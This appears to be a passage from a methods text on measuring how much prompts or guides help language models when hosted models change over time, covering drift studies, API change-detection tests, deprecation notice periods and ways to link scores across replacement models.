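Both kinds of change appear in an early study of ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. They asked with and without an instruction to think step by step, which we can treat as a very short artefact:

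| Receiver | Version | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4 | June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

Anyone who compared GPT-3.5's June score with its March baseline would have credited the instruction with 25.7 points instead of 15.8. For GPT-4, the same mistake would have made the instruction seem to lower the score by 8.5 points, when it had almost no effect.

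For GPT-4, the change in how it used the instruction mattered more than the change in its baseline. With the instruction, its average response fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, because the June version skipped the steps and gave only an answer. Measuring a new baseline in June would have given the correct gain for that month, 0.1 points, but only rescoring the same instruction could show that its gain had fallen from 24.4 points in March.

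Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a second task, counting numbers with a particular property. The instruction's gain fell from 56.6 points to 3.2 for GPT-4 and rose from −1.6 to 20.6 for GPT-3.5. Between the two versions, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed. Answers from a single version varied much less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% within a single version from the same research.

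The prime-number scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly all the numbers composite, so it would have scored about 50% regardless of its ability. OpenAI also offered the March and June versions at the same time under separate dated names. The study therefore shows how much one update can change a receiver, but not that a dated version changed without notice.

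### Detecting a change between measurements

Rescoring anchors takes many runs, so it helps to have a quick way to tell when it is needed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so they compare averages from two periods. They then shuffle the records between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large.

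At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model this way every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly testing its accuracy on 100 algebra questions. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. All but three were in open-weight models, so an open model may still change when another company hosts it.

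Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned these probabilities. The newer method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only text. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that the answer varies even at temperature zero, and then checks whether the frequency of each token changes. But it relies on setting the temperature as low as possible, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the temperature setting as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026.

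New hardware or software can trigger an alarm from these methods even when it has no effect on accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference their test detected was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on a programming benchmark (R² = 0.39). An alarm is therefore a reason to rescore the anchors, since only the new scores can show whether the gain has changed.

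*API-TAIL* describes a test for a different problem, in which a host secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The test learns to ignore honest differences in settings. In audits of 200 requests, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of requests went to another model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected no such substitution in the main comparison when required to allow the same honest differences.

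That tolerance helps catch a dishonest host, but it is unhelpful when repeating a measurement. A new default temperature or system prompt can change a receiver's gain, and *API-TAIL*'s test is designed not to flag such changes.

Another option is to track scores directly. *GardenBench* (2026) is a small benchmark for testing models every day. During a trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The change may explain the dip, but a slight dip over one day could also be noise. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation results. It saves the date, judging model and scores of every run and compares new runs with earlier ones. If the results also change between runs, a shift in the scores could come from either the results or the judge. Scoring a few unchanged items in every run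 would help to separate the two.

### What the remedies cost

The surest way to keep the same receiver is to download open weights and run them on one's own hardware. A checksum, a short code calculated from the files, lets anyone confirm that they have the same weights. The settings matter too. *The Moving Target* (2026) specifies each model's repository and exact revision, numerical precision, decoding method, output limit and chat template, along with a fixed sample of 200 questions. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest also recording the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The version of the serving software is worth recording too.

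This approach requires suitable hardware and rules out receivers whose weights are not public. Enforcing identical outputs also makes the software slower, though *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a scheme called LLM-42 that reduces the slowdown by doing so only for requests that need it.

Choosing a dated version of a hosted model avoids the changes that come with an alias and takes no extra work, but providers retire dated versions too. OpenAI's general policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its date. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini.

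Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, one of the receivers in Hou and colleagues' experiment with hints, on 22 January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but it gives no date.

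Within a single measurement, the experimenter can keep a model update from distorting the gain by interleaving the baseline and aided runs. If all the baseline runs take place on Monday and all the aided runs on Friday, the measured gain includes the effect of any update on Wednesday. If the receiver instead attempts each task with and without the artefact within a few minutes, in random order, an update or an intermittent fault affects both conditions about equally. Interleaving requires a new baseline for every measurement, which doubles the number of runs for one artefact but adds only 5% for 20 artefacts tested together.

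Storing every prompt and output costs little and lets the experimenter rescore old answers when the scoring software changes. But the stored records can't show how a retired receiver would have used a new artefact.

Linking the old receiver's scores to a replacement's requires an overlap period, in which both receivers score the same artefacts before the old one disappears. Suppose four artefacts gain 4, 8, 12 and 16 points with the old receiver and 3, 5, 7 and 9 with the new one. In this tidy example,

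new gain = 1 + 0.5 × old gain

so a later artefact that gains 8 points with the new receiver would probably have gained about 14 with the old one. Real results would scatter around the line, and the conversion is reliable only for similar artefacts and tasks. If the two receivers rank the artefacts very differently, no such formula will work, and the experimenter has to start a new series of scores.

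Testing 20 artefacts and a baseline on 200 tasks takes 4,200 runs per receiver, or 8,400 for both. That is feasible within 60 days if the artefacts and tasks are ready in advance. Starting before the provider announces a retirement is safer, especially with a preview model.

### How a frozen receiver ages

A receiver that never changes can still become a poor test because the artefacts change. As people and models write for stronger readers, more artefacts may, like the skills that Lan and colleagues adapted, omit steps that weaker receivers need. A receiver frozen in 2024 might therefore gain less from newer artefacts even as they become more useful to current models. Rescoring old anchors would not reveal the problem, because the frozen receiver would still use them as well as before.

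A frozen receiver's age can also inflate the measured gain. Its training data contains nothing about software released later, so a guide to that software may help it a great deal, while a current model may already have learned most of what the guide contains.

To check whether a frozen receiver has become outdated, the experimenter can test old and new artefacts on both that receiver and a current one. Suppose artefacts from 2024 raise the frozen receiver's score by 12 points and the current one's by 8, while artefacts from 2026 raise them by 7 and 13. Judged by the frozen receiver alone, artefacts seem to have become less useful, but the current receiver benefits more from the new ones. If the artefacts are meant for current models, the experimenter should replace the frozen receiver, running both for a while to link their scores. The tasks must be hard enough to leave the new receiver room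 to improve, and the old receiver must attempt them too.
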